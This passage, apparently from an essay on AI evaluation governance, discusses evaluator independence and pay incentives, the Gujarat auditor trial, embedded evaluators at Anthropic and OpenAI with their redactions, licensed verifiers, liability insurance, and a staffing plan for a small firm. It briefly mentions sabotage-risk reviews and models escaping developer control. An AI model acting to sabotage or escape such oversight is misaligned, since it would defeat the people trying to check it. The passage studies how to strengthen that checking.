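The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, recommends a looser separation in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). It advises organizations to involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, in regular assessments, and to consult users and affected communities where necessary. Like the federal memorandum on AI, this wouldn't rule out the insurance manager, who didn't develop the assistant. An organization that adopts NIST's wording should add that nobody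 who argued for buying the system may grade it.

Neither document reports an experiment in which effective challenge made verdicts more accurate. They describe what supervisors and standards experts consider good practice. A large bank can afford this more easily than a small firm, since a dedicated validator must be paid a salary. Someone who validates the same colleague's models for years may also start avoiding disagreements with that colleague.

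### Who picks and pays the auditor

The organization usually chooses and pays an outside evaluator, which gives the evaluator a stake in being hired again, even though using an outsider seems to avoid the problems of colleagues and careers. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Many securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings.

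An outside evaluator who wants repeat business can favour the client without lying, by accepting the client's test cases, leaving an awkward question out of scope, or describing a serious fault as an opportunity for improvement. The UN reports commissioned by the units they covered were more favourable, even though outside experts usually did the research.

The best test of a remedy comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year randomized trial, which they described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

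The trial covered 473 plants, about half of which kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed the market in several ways at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical teams repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors wanted plants to pass without looking suspiciously clean.

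Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a pollution standard. The plants they audited also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because the plants expected the regulator to act on the more accurate reports.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much random assignment, the central fee, and the repeated measurements each contributed to the improvement. An organization that copies only the central payment might get much less benefit. The reform also required fees high enough to cover real measurements, trained staff for the return visits, and a public body to run the pool.

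In Gujarat, a second team can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney again. The insurer's case is fairly similar, since a second person can reread a letter and check its deadline. Many AI safety questions have no equivalent measurement. A forecast of whether next year's model could escape its developer's control, for example, is much harder to check. For such questions, random assignment and central pay could still remove a reason for leniency, but nobody could reward evaluators for accuracy soon after they report.

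### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their laboratories, an arrangement supporters call embedded evaluation. One argument for it is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in a model's development than outside tests usually take place. Apollo evaluates AI models and wants to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on that interest.

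On 18 September, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code among Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic also said the money should come from a pooled or government fund, but that neither exists yet.

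Accenture therefore has two possible reasons to want a favourable verdict, its evaluation contract and its own staff's dependence on the tool. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations published AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One condition is that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they evaluate. Accenture seems to fail that condition. This doesn't make its tests wrong, and its experience of how businesses use AI may help it find faults that a research group would miss.

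METR's arrangement puts more distance between the evaluator and the company. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and work in its offices. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive details. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

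METR is funded by donations. For its first long assessment inside Anthropic, it took no payment from the company but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The tokens are a small financial stake compared with Accenture's contract. METR's reliance on access may matter more, because its work would lose much of its value if Anthropic stopped inviting it. Similarly, Adan and colleagues treat credits from a provider as only partial control because the provider can withdraw them.

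#### What the access revealed

For the assessment, METR staff estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

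Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR could read the private version of that report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. One of its leading indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but readers could not have learned from it how close the company was to a factor of two.

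In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published that disagreement, which is some evidence that embedded evaluators can contradict their host in public. The evidence is weaker because the finding also suggests rapid progress, which impresses investors.

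#### What Anthropic removed

Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a legitimate reason, and also a safety reason if fast AI progress is dangerous. But such information includes much of the evidence needed to assess how fast progress is.

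METR had the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. For that review, it read the full text and judged Anthropic's redactions by set criteria, including their scope and the reasons given for them. Readers who can't see the evidence can then at least learn whether someone outside the company thought it was reasonable to hide it.

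The signatories of the September letter would go further. They accept redactions only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety, and they want a time limit on the redaction process. They also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to a company's board and to keep their funding after an unflattering report. A board that receives the full findings can act on evidence the public never sees. This partly makes up for the redactions, though it doesn't help with harms the board is willing to accept.

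#### OpenAI's arrangement

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes separate assessments, each with an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised on 12 September.

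An agreed scope is practical because four small organizations can't examine everything, and a narrow question may get a better answer. But it also gives the company some say over which questions they ask. Delaying a finding can matter as much as redacting it. OpenAI launched Astra two days after it confirmed the model's Critical rating, so a two-week delay in publishing a finding about safeguards could have kept that finding from the public until after the launch.

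Both companies chose their evaluators, and both could presumably decline to renew the arrangement. Compared with the Gujarat trial, METR's donations deal with part of the payment problem, but nobody assigns the evaluators at random or routinely sends a second team to repeat their work. Several organizations working inside one company could check each other's work if their questions overlap. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. The public record so far contains findings but no clear case of an embedded evaluator stopping a launch.

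### Licensed verifiers and liability insurers

Some critics want the law to decide who may evaluate AI. Under the leading proposals, a government would license independent verification organizations to check whether AI systems meet certain standards. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring outside checks. From 2028, large AI developers there will need an annual audit of catastrophic risks by a financially independent auditor. Connecticut has set up a voluntary pilot with up to five verifiers. A California law passed in September 2026 lets organizations earn an official designation, but nobody has to hire them.

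A licence can keep out incompetent verifiers, but competent ones will still want to be hired again. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that companies pay compulsory fees into a fund, and that a separately governed administrator select, assign and pay the verifiers. They would also bar verifiers from selling advice to companies they evaluate. They cite the board that oversees American company auditors, which is funded by compulsory fees. That board is a good precedent for collecting the money, but Gujarat is a better one for assigning verifiers, because American companies still choose their own auditors.

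The authors' affiliations include two organizations that work on AI evaluation, so they may have an interest in a well-funded market for it. They acknowledge that there are few qualified evaluators, that many of these share social and professional circles with the developers, and that no validated test exists for some questions. A fund could therefore assign evaluators fairly and still get poor evaluations. It would also create a powerful administrator, who could come under pressure from politicians instead of companies.

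AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk charges too little and loses money. Suppose a policy covers $100 million of damage and the true chance of a claim for the full amount is 2% a year, so the expected cost is $2 million a year. If the insurer accepts the developer's estimate of 1% and charges $1 million, it loses an average of $1 million a year, before its other expenses.

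This gives the evaluator a stake in accuracy, which neither a licence nor a fee from a pool can do by itself. But the stake covers only losses the insurer has to pay. If the worst disaster would cost $10 billion, a policy with a $100 million limit covers 1% of it, and the insurer has little financial reason to study the rest. Harms that nobody traces to the system don't lead to claims. A claimant who assumes she misread her letter won't sue, so a liability insurer could profit for years without learning that the assistant's deadlines were wrong. Insurers are also likely to price rare and new risks badly at first, because they have few past claims to learn from.

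### A division of labour for a small organization

If the insurance manager's company has only 40 employees, it can't set up a pooled fund or host six evaluators on site, but it can still divide the work among three people.

The manager lists the assistant's known failures, hands over the full record of its letters, and answers questions about how it works. She can object to a draft in writing, and her objection goes to the directors unedited. She doesn't choose the sample or change the verdict.

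The head of finance, who took no side in the purchase, sets the criteria and signs off on the evaluation. Before anyone looks at the results, he sets out on one page which decision the evaluation will inform, what counts as a serious error, and what result would pause the assistant. He doesn't need to be an AI expert, but he should be able to ask why an error counts as minor and refuse to sign until he understands the answer. He reports to the directors, who must not let the manager influence his pay or appraisal. If he approved the assistant's budget, he has a stake too, and somebody else should sign.

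The third person, an experienced claims handler on another team, can see the incidents. She draws the random sample herself and reads the original letters and complaints, including drafts that clerks corrected before posting. Staff can report problems to her without going through the manager. She sends the error count to the head of finance and the manager at the same time, so neither can revise it before the other sees it.

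If she spends four minutes on each letter, a monthly sample of 300 takes 20 hours. The firm could limit the sample to letters about appeals, where a mistake does the most damage, or check 300 a month only until it has a few months of results. It could also trade reviewers with a similar firm if confidentiality rules allow. Even 300 letters without an error can't rule out an error rate just below 1%, so the head of finance should sign a statement of what the sample showed rather than declare the assistant safe. The directors then decide whether to keep using it.

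The evidence for the parts of this arrangement varies, and nobody has tested the whole of it on an AI system.

| Part of the arrangement | Tested or reasoned? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who didn't choose the system grades it | Tested on investments and staff ratings, with mixed results | The grader knows less about the system |
| The criteria come before the results | Tested on students' investments | A poor rule can cause false alarms |
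| The champion doesn't pick or pay the grader | Tested on pollution auditors, as part of a package | Somebody else has to find the money |
| A second person checks the original records | Tested on pollution auditors, in the same package | About 20 hours a month in this example |
| The champion gives evidence but no verdict | Reasoned from her knowledge and her stake | Disputes take longer to settle |
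| Staff report incidents to someone outside her team | Reasoned from studies of loan officers and software projects | The manager may feel that colleagues distrust her |

The directors can reduce that last drawback by assigning the same three roles for every system the company buys. Then nobody has to accuse the manager of anything, and she may later check somebody else's system.
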